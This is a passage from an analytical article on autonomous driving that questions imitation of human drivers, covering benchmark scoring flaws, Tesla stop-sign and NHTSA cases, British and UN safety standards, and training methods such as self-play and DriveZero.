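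Whether that is a driving fault depends on the planner used to measure progress. If PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres in four seconds and the driver covered 35, the driver scores 94.8 even with full marks for everything else. The driver may have been needlessly slow, or may have slowed for a child on the pavement whom the planner's rules ignore. The *NAVSIM* paper says that imitating humans can't fully solve the progress component, because the maximum comes from a planner with privileged information. PDM-Closed isn't the better driver, either. The results listed in *DriveZero* give it 99.9% for progress but only 94.6% for avoiding collisions, 89.9% for time to collision and a PDMS of 89.1. Most of the missing 5.2 points therefore probably reflect the choice of reference planner.

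The drivers' full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and passing the time-to-collision test are also weaker evidence of good driving than they seem, because they follow from how the test scenes were selected. NAVSIM's designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, partly to get rid of faulty annotations and partly to ensure that an acceptable solution existed. A collision limits the score to 50, failing the time-to-collision test limits it to 58, and leaving the road reduces it to zero, so the only faults that could remain in the test set were slow or uncomfortable driving.

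Before this filtering, the human scored 91. The unfiltered collection includes real driving mistakes, but also labeling errors, such as a badly drawn box around a parked car, which can register as a collision. It also contains many trivial scenes, and a car that held its speed and direction scored 79 on it, compared with about 21 on the filtered test set. The designers filtered the training scenes in the same way, so a policy trained on the standard NAVSIM data learns only from human driving that already scored well.

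PDMS also has no term for the speed limit, and the *NAVSIM* paper lists stop signs and traffic lights among the rules the metric leaves out. Suppose two drivers approach a stop sign with no other traffic around, where PDM-Closed could cover 20 metres. One comes to a full stop and covers 14 metres, while the other rolls through and covers 18. If both get full marks for everything else, the first scores 87.5 and the second 95.8. A driver can therefore get a high PDMS while committing the kind of fault that premise 4 is about.

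### Rules that the human broke too

NAVSIM's second version fills some of these gaps. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe its score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = 100 · NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · LK + 2 · HC + 2 · EC) / 16

The new multipliers are for driving in the correct direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). LK measures lane keeping. Two comfort terms, HC and EC, replace the old one. HC measures whether the plan smoothly continues the car's earlier motion, and EC measures whether successive plans agree.

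These terms reveal different faults. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picked out the scenes in which the human drivers scored worst under each version.

| Average human score | Scenes with PDMS below 85 | Scenes with EPDMS below 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 60.1 | 83.2 |
| Traffic lights | not scored | 70.4 |
| Lane keeping | not scored | 46.2 |
| Overall | 82.3 | 50.0 |

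Under the first version, the worst human driving is mainly slow. Under the second, drivers broke the traffic-light rule in about 30% of the worst scenes and often failed to keep to their lane. Some of these failures are surely false alarms, since a driver has to leave the lane to get around a parked lorry. Others look real, and Lian and colleagues show one driver in Singapore travelling in the opposite lane and one in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light.

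In ordinary use, EPDMS does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same recorded scene. *DriveWLA* (2026) reports that the metric replaces a planner's component score with 1 wherever the human scored 0, for every component except EC. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), this replacement applies only to the original recorded scenes, not to the artificial ones in the benchmark's second stage, which start the car from a slightly different position.

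Cao and colleagues introduced the filter to avoid penalising planners for faulty labels, or for sensible manoeuvres such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. This aim is reasonable, but the filter treats the left turn in Las Vegas the same way, so a planner that turns against the light there gets the same full marks for traffic lights as one that waits. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overlooking important failures, because "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety".

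The filter also makes the score unsuitable for testing premise 4, because it builds part of that premise into the score. If someone applied the filter to the human drivers themselves, each total failure on a filtered component would become a full mark, and their traffic-light score would rise from 70.4 to 100.

### Replaying the human in a simulator

The nuPlan simulator runs for 15 seconds instead of four. Its closed-loop score also ranges from 0 to 100. *CaRL* (2025) describes the score as an average of progress, time to collision, comfort and compliance with the speed limit. Dauner and colleagues write that this average is then multiplied by penalties, and that hitting a vehicle usually reduces the whole scenario's score to zero.

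Researchers score the human driver by having a simulated car follow the recorded path. The score depends heavily on how the other cars behave. They can either repeat their own recordings or react to the simulated car. In nuPlan, the reacting cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the distance-keeping formula that Dauner and colleagues tested as a planner. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a neural network trained to react as recorded drivers do. The table combines the results from *nuPlan-R* with those from *DriveZero* for traffic that repeats its recording.

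| Replayed human's score | Recorded traffic | Cars following the formula | Cars controlled by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 94.0 | 75.9 | 94.3 |
| Hard scenarios | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The human's path is the same in all three columns, so the drop of 17 or 18 points in the middle one can't be due to worse driving. The score drops because the replayed car can't react to other vehicles. Suppose a van slowed down in the original drive to let the driver merge. In the simulator, the formula makes the van respond only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so it fills the gap. A real driver would wait, but the replayed car follows its old path into the side of the van. On the random scenarios, the drop is equivalent to about one scenario in five going from a typical score to zero.

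How the other cars are controlled can determine whether a planner scores above or below the human. PDM-Closed, which is built on IDM, scores 75.2 on the hard scenarios when the other cars follow the formula, so it appears to beat the human by more than six points. When the network controls the traffic, it scores 67.3, which is 18.5 points below the human. Anyone who reports that a planner outscores the human on nuPlan should therefore say how the traffic was controlled when the human was scored.

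The network also biases the comparison, in favor of the replayed human. It controls only the cars that interact most with the tested vehicle, while the rest repeat their recordings. Because it learned from recorded traffic, the cars it controls tend to do roughly what the original ones did. The first column is probably the fairest, since the people around the driver were responding to that driver's path.

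The human driver falls 6 points short of full marks in random scenarios and 14 short in hard ones. Some of this shortfall must reflect real driving faults, since many of nuPlan's scenes show speeding, and some is measurement error. When Peng and colleagues replayed the recorded motion of the surrounding vehicles in the hard scenarios for eight seconds, the simulator counted 4.36% of the vehicles as leaving the road and reported a 0.40% rate of collisions between them. Real cars don't hit each other nearly that often, so most of these collisions must come from errors in the recorded positions or sizes. The same errors can lower the human driver's score.

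### Asking people to grade the paths

Automatic scores require a map and the position of every relevant object, which is a problem in unusual situations. Xu and colleagues note, for example, that time to collision is hard to define for a flock of birds on the road. They therefore asked trained people to judge the driving for WOD-E2E.

The dataset contains 4,021 segments of rare events, such as roadworks, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, an automatic search kept about 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that. The dataset therefore shows how people and planners handle difficult moments, but not how well anyone drives in ordinary conditions.

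For each segment, the raters first find the moment when the vehicle has to make a decision. A motion-prediction model then proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and a program usually narrows these to fewer than a dozen. The raters pick three, at least one of which must be a good choice. The other two should be different and may be worse. The raters then grade each of the three on the 10-point scale described earlier, and the best always gets at least a 6.

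To compare a planner's path with these three, Xu and colleagues draw a box around each graded path at three and five seconds. At 40 km/h or more, the box at three seconds extends 4 metres ahead and behind and 1 metre to each side. A plan inside the box gets the path's grade s. Outside it, the plan gets

s · 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the plan's distance from the graded path divided by the distance to the edge of the box, measured in whichever direction makes r larger. The planner's score is the best of its three results, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4. If the raters gave a path 10 points, a plan 0.9 metres to its side at three seconds also gets 10 for that moment. At 1.2 metres it gets 6.3, and at 1.5 metres it gets 3.2. The score still measures distance, but from paths that people have judged good or bad.

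The ratings don't measure how good the recorded driving was, because the raters graded three paths from the motion-prediction model, not the recorded path. If the recorded path scored well by the formula, that would show it was close to a path the raters liked, which is useful but indirect evidence.

The link between distance from the recorded path and rater score is another indirect test of the recorded driving. If raters nearly always preferred the recorded path, planners that stay closer to it should score reliably higher. The link was only mild among the 19 entries. WayNet scored poorly although it stayed close to the recorded paths, about 2.8 metres away on average. HMVLM scored 7.74, near the top, and was farther away than many entries. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports a later planner that also scored 7.74, with an average distance over five seconds of 2.81 metres,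 almost the same as WayNet's.

Two of the entries, Poutine and AutoVLA, started from the same family of language models and went through reinforcement learning, but with different rewards. Poutine, rewarded for its rater score, reached 7.99, while AutoVLA, rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues think the reward is the main reason Poutine gained more from this training. However, the two models also learned from different datasets, and Poutine had the advantage of training on the measure used in the test.

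None of this is strong evidence that the recorded driving was bad. The rater score is constant inside a box, while the average distance keeps falling as a plan gets closer, so the two would diverge somewhat even if every recorded path deserved a 10. A direct test would have raters grade the recorded path among the other candidates without knowing which one it was.

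## Human custom, traffic law and what passengers want

Copying ordinary drivers can be defended even if they don't drive well, because everyone on the road has to predict what nearby cars will do from how people usually drive. A manoeuvre that would be better on an empty road can be more dangerous in traffic because it surprises someone. On this view, an action can be right partly because it is common, and human-like driving becomes a goal in itself.

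Britain's Department for Transport accepts part of this argument in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles. It warns that automated cars may drive differently from people, which may create new risks where the two share the road. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence thought an overly cautious car could provoke people into driving more aggressively.

### When to drive like everyone else

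Merging is probably the strongest argument for following custom. Suppose motorway traffic is moving at 100 km/h with two seconds between cars. Human drivers often join by taking one of these gaps, which leaves about a second in front and a second behind, and the driver behind then eases off. A policy that requires two seconds on each side needs a four-second gap. If there isn't one before the slip road ends, the car has to stop and join from a standstill. Accelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared, it takes 11 seconds to reach 100 km/h, and in that time a car already at that speed gains about 155 metres on it. Waiting for a larger gap has therefore made the merge harder, because the car now needs a gap of more than five and a half seconds behind it.

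A cloned policy can also learn from examples to creep forward at a blind junction. If a hedge hides the main road, a car that waits at the line until it can see that the road is clear may wait forever. People stop, edge forward until they can see, and stop again if something is coming. Drivers on the main road see the bonnet advancing slowly and understand that the other driver is trying to look.

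Passengers may also expect such habits when the car doesn't need them. *Driving Style*, a study of human-like and machine-like automated vehicles, quotes a participant whose vehicle went through a junction without stopping to check. The participant knew nothing was coming but still remarked that a driver would normally have stopped.

The case for keeping pace with traffic is weaker. Suppose the limit is 80 km/h and everyone else drives at 90, three seconds apart. Another car will catch up with a car that obeys the limit about every 27 seconds, and each of those drivers has to brake or overtake. Speeding up to 90 avoids this, but it gives the car 27% more energy in a crash and adds one more speeding car. Outside a school, the people most at risk are children on foot, who gain nothing from smooth traffic.

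Custom does not justify tailgating. No driver relies on having a car half a second behind them, so a policy can leave a two-second gap without dangerously surprising anyone. Other drivers may cut into the gap, but dropping back delays the car by only about two seconds each time.

A custom is worth copying for safety if other people rely on it and could be hurt if a car departs from it, not just because it is common. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. This suggests a car can differ from the average driver and still be safer in ordinary traffic, although the figure doesn't show which differences helped, and Waymo's cars presumably follow many human customs too.

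### What happened at Tesla's stop signs

The argument from custom favours a full stop at a stop sign, even if hardly anyone makes one. A pedestrian or cyclist on the crossing road relies on the car stopping and has much more to lose than the driver behind. That driver may expect the car to roll through and could run into it if it stops, but can see the sign and the brake lights, and the collision would usually be slow.

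In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated a pre-release form of version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which was trained on video clips. During the drive, according to InsideEVs, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, citing data the company had analysed. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

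The 0.5% figure comes from a company's remark during a demonstration. The report doesn't say whether a car that slowed to 1 km/h counted as stopped, or how often there was cross traffic, which makes people stop more often. If the figure is roughly right, the problem for cloning is much worse than in the earlier example, where 30% of drivers stopped. A policy that sampled actions in the recorded proportions would stop at one sign in 200. To give full stops as much influence on training as rolling ones, developers would have to weight each full stop 199 times as heavily or collect many more full stops.

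Musk's remarks suggest that Tesla did something of this kind. He said large amounts of mediocre data don't improve driving. When the car tried to go straight through a red light because the left-turn light had turned green, he stopped it and said the solution was to "feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights", as Vice reported. So he expected the network to learn the right behaviour from different examples, without a programmer writing a new rule.

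The car also slowed at one stop sign without fully stopping and drove over the painted line. A network that had learned the custom of rolling through stop signs would probably do this, but it is a single incident, and the network may have misjudged where the line was.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled FSD because its engineers had deliberately programmed it to roll through some stop signs. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), objected, and Tesla removed the function with a software update, according to *FSD vs. Rolling Stops*, a blog post by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories. The recall came about two years before version 12 reached ordinary customers, so it isn't evidence that a cloned network had learned rolling stops from human drivers.

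The two kinds of rolling stop also need different fixes. Engineers can switch off a programmed function, but to remove a habit that a network has learned from thousands of drivers, they have to retrain the network or add a rule that overrides it. The recall shows that NHTSA would not accept rolling stops as a feature. The claim that regulators' insistence led Tesla to train the later network differently is based on Musk's account.

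Basenor reports that current versions are designed to stop fully, and that owners have noticed a "double stop", in which the car stops at the line, creeps forward for a better view and stops again. The double stop combines the legal stop with the useful human habit of creeping, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them at this junction, although some find it stilted.

### Investigations into traffic violations

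In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, 14 involving crashes, and that some cars had driven through red lights or against the direction of traffic. EVMagz described a later letter to Tesla that raised the total to 80: 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts. NHTSA asked Tesla to respond by 19 January 2026. It asked whether the system could detect signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them properly.

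These violations are poor examples of inherited custom. Most drivers don't go through red lights or travel in the wrong direction, so a policy that copied them faithfully would rarely do so either. Failing to see a light, or connecting the wrong light with the lane, seems a likelier explanation. (A separate NHTSA investigation, into FSD in poor visibility, has moved on to a more advanced stage called an engineering analysis.)

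Speeding is a more plausible case of copying. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis allegedly exceeding the speed limit in active school zones (Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones*, 2026). The petition includes video of several incidents and covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. At the time of the report, NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation. Even if the claim is true, the cars may have misread the signs rather than learned to speed from people.

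In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that its driver-assistance system had been engaged. That doesn't establish that the system had learned to roll through stop signs, because it could have missed the sign.

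Traffic violations don't show that a system relies mainly on imitation. Claims Journal notes that US authorities are also investigating Waymo, whose cars use hand-written rules as well as learned behaviour, for failing to slow or stop properly for school buses.

### Passengers who misjudge their own driving

Another argument for human-like driving is that customers want it. An aggressive driver might be impatient in a timid car, so a car could learn its driving style from its owner. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a car that drives as they do.

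Basu and colleagues recruited 15 students, aged 18 to 31, to drive a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. The 9.6-mile course included merging, changing lanes behind a slow car and turning at junctions. In a later session, the participants rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out twitches in the steering so that participants wouldn't recognise their own drives.

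The researchers measured how defensive each style was from features such as distance to the car in front, braking distance and speed in turns. Participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Overall, they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Yet in each situation, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. Between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was.

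If owners want a car to drive the way they believe they drive, recordings of their actual driving are the wrong examples for learning their style. Inverse reinforcement learning also has a problem, because a driver may want different things as a passenger than behind the wheel.

The study was small, and the statistical test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four situations when tested separately. In one of the others, the average participant preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own, partly because several had driven more defensively than any of the alternatives. The simulator also didn't move, which may have affected how fast the ride felt.

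Later work supports the idea that preferences vary, but is less clear about the direction. In another simulator study, *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues report that the preferred style depends on the situation and on how much people trust the car. A study described in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* found that people who trusted self-driving cars wanted one that matched their own style. Neither study directly replicated Basu's experiment. Basu's result is therefore good reason to doubt that owners want cars that drive as they do, but weak evidence that they prefer any particular style.

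Passengers' preferences also leave out everyone else on the road, including the cyclist at the stop sign.

### The careful and competent driver

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than average ones. The law already holds human drivers to this standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

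In its 2026 consultation, the department says this standard is higher than the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or capable but careless. The difference could be large. Suppose a tenth of driving is impaired or distracted and causes half of all crashes. The other nine-tenths then has a crash rate 56% of the average, so a car only as safe as the average driver would crash 1.8 times as often as unimpaired, attentive drivers.

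The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had also considered requiring self-driving cars to be "safer than the average human driver", or to meet the stricter standard of a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some respondents to the government's later call for evidence thought "careful and competent" too low a standard for machines that don't get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one could delay cars that would make the roads safer.

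"Careful and competent" isn't precisely defined either. The department proposes to judge it by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, because early trials will be too small to show reliable differences in crash rates. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test, comparing the car with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The draft British principles include both following traffic law and behaving predictably, but do not rank them in case they conflict. The Act leaves some room for mistakes, since a car counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. But a car that rolled through 199 of 200 stop signs could hardly meet that condition, however closely it matched Tesla's recorded drivers. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go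 to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

New UN rules use nearly the same standard. A UN forum approved them in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would enter into force in about a month. But under the United Nations' formal treaty notice (2026), the regulation on vehicle approval, UN Regulation No. 185, can't take effect before late January 2027, because the treaty's parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

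Manufacturers can apply the standard by comparing the car with a model of a reference driver, assessing its behaviour directly, or combining several approaches, according to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. They have to explain their choice, and data on real drivers must be suitably selected and interpreted. Japan has asked whether extra rules are needed for networks that go straight from sensor data to driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, at a UN meeting in October 2026, Japan pointed out that the reasons for such a network's decisions are hard to trace.

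The British draft is more specific about human data. When developers use human driving data to show that a car is safe, the drivers should represent those who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This principle covers safety assessment and doesn't directly regulate training footage. A developer who wanted to train on the same kind of driver would have to select drivers from a dashcam archive by how they drove, since the footage rarely shows who was drunk or distracted.

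## Training policies to drive better than their demonstrators

The mildest way to relax the assumption that recorded actions are right is to select careful drivers from an archive and trust only their recordings. Other methods treat the recorded path as a starting point, and the most radical use the recording only as a setting in which the policy can practise. The less a method relies on the driver, the more it needs another way to distinguish good driving from bad, usually a score written by engineers.

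### Weighting and ranking the recordings

Developers don't have to choose between keeping a clip and throwing it away. In 2019, Wu and co-authors proposed giving demonstrations *confidence scores*, which estimate how likely each recorded action is to have come from an optimal demonstrator. People score a sample of the actions, and a classifier trained on that sample scores the rest. In behaviour cloning, the scores can serve as weights on the loss:

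L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Suppose that at the stop sign where 30% of drivers stop, a full stop gets a weight of 0.9 and a rolling stop 0.2. The full stops then have a total weight of 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.27 and the rolling stops 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14, so a policy trained with cross-entropy learns to stop 66% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action, it stops every time, although most of its demonstrators didn't.

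Weights can't teach an action that nobody took. A method that Brown and co-authors published in the same year can, at least in principle. It needs only rankings, which are often easier to give than scores, and uses them to learn a reward R. Training makes the rankings as probable as possible under the formula

P(B is better than A) = exp R(B) / ( exp R(A) + exp R(B) )

where R(A) is the total reward of drive A. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour that maximises R. On Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

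A policy trained on a reward learned from ranked demonstrations can drive better than the demonstrators because the reward extrapolates to behavior none of them showed. Suppose three drivers cross the stop line at 20, 10 and 5 km/h, and raters prefer the slower ones. A reward that falls with speed at the line fits these rankings, and it is highest for a full stop, which none of the three made. But suppose the raters also prefer a two-second following gap to one second, and one second to half a second. The learned reward may keep rising with the gap, because the rankings don't show where a longer gap stops being better, and the policy will then drop back as far as it can.

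Companies say little about how they pick good drivers. Yaak separates instructors from learners, and Musk has said that mediocre data doesn't help, without explaining how Tesla identifies such data. KE:SAI notes that NVIDIA has not released the 80,000 curated hours used to train Alpamayo 1 or the model's training recipe, so outsiders can't check whether NVIDIA selected the data for driving quality.

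### Adding variations of the recorded path

Human raters aren't necessary if a program can score the driving. Rao and colleagues, who found about 27 acceptable alternatives to each recorded path, used them to train a planner called DriveSTA. Every alternative is a smooth deformation of the path the driver took. A path has eight points, half a second apart, and the deformation shifts point t by

b(r) · u, where r = (t − 1)/7 and b(r) = 6r⁵ − 15r⁴ + 10r³

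Here u is the shift at the last point. If u is one metre to the left, the path moves left by 0.37 metres after two seconds, 0.86 metres after three and the full metre after four. If u points forwards, the car covers more ground in the same time, so it drives faster.

The program tries 3,072 shifts for each scene, or up to 32,768 if good ones are hard to find, and chooses three-quarters of them from close to shifts that have already scored well. It then gives each path a PDMS. About half scored 100 and a third scored zero.

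DriveSTA proposes 64 paths for every scene. Training moves the proposal nearest the driver's path closer to that path, and moves up to eight proposals towards different good alternatives. Another part of the network learns to predict the score of any path. The failed variations help because the network needs examples of paths that hit something or leave the road. A second stage refines the 64 proposals, and the planner outputs the one with the highest predicted score.

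DriveSTA reached a PDMS of 95.1, or 95.6 with 129,409 additional simulated scenes, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. Rao and colleagues report each training run's best result on the test itself, which probably overstates the planner's performance slightly.

In 55% of the scenes with acceptable alternatives, at least one alternative outscored the driver. Drivers who scored below 95 nearly always lost points for making too little progress, so outscoring them mostly meant getting further in four seconds.

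The alternatives also contributed less than the headline suggests. A first-stage version trained without them scored 93.9, and adding the alternatives and the archived failures raised this to 94.8. Even without the alternatives, the best of the 64 proposals averaged 99.3, so by this measure the planner had usually proposed an almost perfect path and then picked another one. This fits the view that imitation only needs to supply good candidates, as long as something else can recognise them.

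### Combining imitation with a reward

Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough*, from 2022, gave a single policy both aims at once. In simplified form, training maximised

expected reward + λ · average of log π( driver's action | observation )

The reward penalised collisions and leaving the road, and λ set how closely the policy had to resemble the driver. The reward could be this simple because the policy learned the rest through imitation, such as how much room to give a cyclist. In the most difficult test scenarios, combining imitation with the reward led to over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

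But imitation and reinforcement learning can conflict. If a driver clips a kerb, imitation rewards the policy for doing the same, while reinforcement learning penalises it. Lian and colleagues argue that training one network on both can leave it stuck between them, and that adding reinforcement learning afterwards can even make the policy worse than it was after imitation alone. Their system, PaIR-Drive, therefore trains one network to copy the human path and, in parallel, a second network that takes the human path as input and learns to change it.

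The second network works through the path a step at a time. At each step it predicts small offsets for different intentions, such as moving left or slowing down, so one path branches into a tree of many. The NAVSIM simulator scores the branches, and training compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Three branches with scores of 60, 80 and 100 get values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training makes the third more likely and the first less likely, whatever the human did.

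Lian and colleagues tested this on scenes where the human drivers had done badly. Refining the human paths raised the average score only from 82.3 to 83.9 on the first version of the NAVSIM metric, but from 50.0 to 60.8 on the second. Lane keeping improved from 46.2 to 66.5. Traffic-light compliance rose from 70.4 to 77.5, which still leaves traffic-light violations in more than a fifth of those scenes.

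A car on the road couldn't get these gains, because PaIR-Drive started from the recorded path of the drive it was improving. The car would have to start from a path that its own cloned policy proposes. When PaIR-Drive started from such paths on the full test set, it raised one cloned planner's score from 84.0 to 89.7 and a stronger one's from 88.1 to 91.2, or to 94.0 with a best-of-six strategy. The human drivers scored 94.7 in the same comparison. So PaIR-Drive can correct some human mistakes, but the complete system didn't outscore the humans.

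### Learning to drive by self-play

*Self-play* removes the human driver from training altogether. A policy practises against copies of itself, as game-playing programs have done for years. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to traffic with a simulator called GIGAFLOW, which runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. One six-million-parameter network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

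Each road user starts at a random place on one of eight synthetic maps and has to reach a series of destinations. It earns reward for reaching them and for keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, harsh movements, and running red lights or stop signs. The size of each reward and penalty varies randomly between road users. The network controlling a road user receives that user's values as input, but not those of the others. As a result, some cars drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. A policy has to cope with all of them to reach its destination.

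Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one eight-processor machine and cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total. Early on, the cars left their lanes and crashed. Later they alternated at merges and made multi-point turns to get around accidents, although nobody had programmed or demonstrated either behaviour. Most of the driving soon became routine, as most dashcam footage is, so the training procedure discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those where an action had turned out better or worse than expected.

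The policy outscored the best specialised planners on three benchmarks without training on data from any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and blamed none on the policy. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights.

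Reproducing this has proved difficult. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with networks about a tenth of the size. Their policies had driving scores of 29 and 30 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, reports that a later open-source version matched GIGAFLOW's benchmark results with agents trained only on synthetic maps, and that the original recipe now runs on one processor instead of eight. Other teams can therefore reproduce GIGAFLOW's success, but it depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

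GIGAFLOW's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, so it can't drive from a camera image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, 2026) extended self-play to images with a system called Gigapixel. Its student policy receives only simple rendered images. As the student drives, a teacher policy that receives the numbers corrects it, much as in DAgger. Performance improved in proportion to the amount of self-play.

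### DriveZero: a teacher with full information and a student with cameras

The carmaker Xiaomi's *DriveZero* also uses a teacher and a student, but trains the student on real camera images. The teacher learns first, in simulated worlds built from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. In half of the worlds the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the other half they follow the IDM formula. The teacher controls one car, five times a second, for up to 110 steps. Its reward at each step is

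r = h + (1 − d) · ( g + (1/110) · q₁ · q₂ · q₃ · q₄ · q₅ · q₆ )

Here h is the penalty for a serious failure. A collision scores −1, and leaving the road scores a base of −2, adjusted for speed. The value of d is 1 if the failure ends the drive and 0 otherwise. The car gets a bonus g of 0.5 the first time it comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. The six q values, each between 0 and 1, measure crossing into other lanes, distance from the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding.

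Because the formula multiplies the six values, a comfortable ride can't make up for tailgating. If all six are 0.9, the product is only 0.53. A flawless drive of 110 steps earns 1 point from this part and 0.5 from the goal.

For each recorded camera frame, the teacher then produces an example for the student by starting from the exact positions of everything in the scene and driving for four simulated seconds. The student receives images from four cameras and proposes 64 paths, and training pulls the closest one towards the teacher's path. As in DriveSTA, a separate part of the network learns to predict the components of PDMS and picks the path with the best predicted score. The teacher can also drive to other destinations from the same frame, so the student can get an example of turning left even if the human went straight on.

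With 237,000 extra simulated scenes, the student outscored the human drivers.

| | Human drivers | DriveZero student |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the road | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| PDMS | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The student outscored the humans only on progress, which gained it about two points. It lost roughly a point and a half of that by doing worse on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. The selection of the test scenes had guaranteed the humans nearly full marks on those three measures, so the comparison is slightly biased against the student. Still, a passenger might not agree that the student drove better. In the examples *DriveZero* shows, the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, and the student drives on.

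The teacher's results are more convincing. When the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, which is the fairest setting for a replayed human, the teacher scored 94.5 on nuPlan's random scenarios, compared with 94.0 for the human. On the hard scenarios, the teacher scored 90.0 and the human scored 86.0.

Human drivers still influence the system, even though it never copies their paths. Their recordings supply the scenes, much of the traffic and the training goals, which are places the recorded car later reached. If a driver strayed into the wrong lane, the goal may be in that lane too, although the program moves half of the goals to the centre of a nearby lane. GIGAFLOW uses synthetic maps and random destinations, so it doesn't depend on human drivers for these either.

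### When the reward is wrong

GIGAFLOW and DriveZero assume that the reward is right instead of assuming that the driver was. One could object that this only replaces one questionable assumption with another.

The teacher's reward in *DriveZero* has no term for red lights. In a separate experiment, *DriveZero* added one and counted violations in scenes where the human had obeyed the light. The violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The nuPlan score has no penalty for running red lights, so stopping for one only reduces progress. A developer choosing between the two versions by score would pick the one that runs more red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while in nuPlan it can be an advantage.

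The reward for the cars in Tartu included a penalty for crossing a red stop line, but on the map this line covered only the lane entering the junction, so a car could avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that the car had done this in about 16% of them. Most of the others were counted as violations because CARLA, unlike the reward, also penalises a car that crosses the line legally but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

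The same cars learned to roll through stop signs without observing a human driver. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues left out any penalty for not stopping. In 62% of the 117 violations they reviewed in CARLA, there was nobody the car needed to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Dropping imitation therefore won't eliminate rolling stops unless the reward penalizes them.

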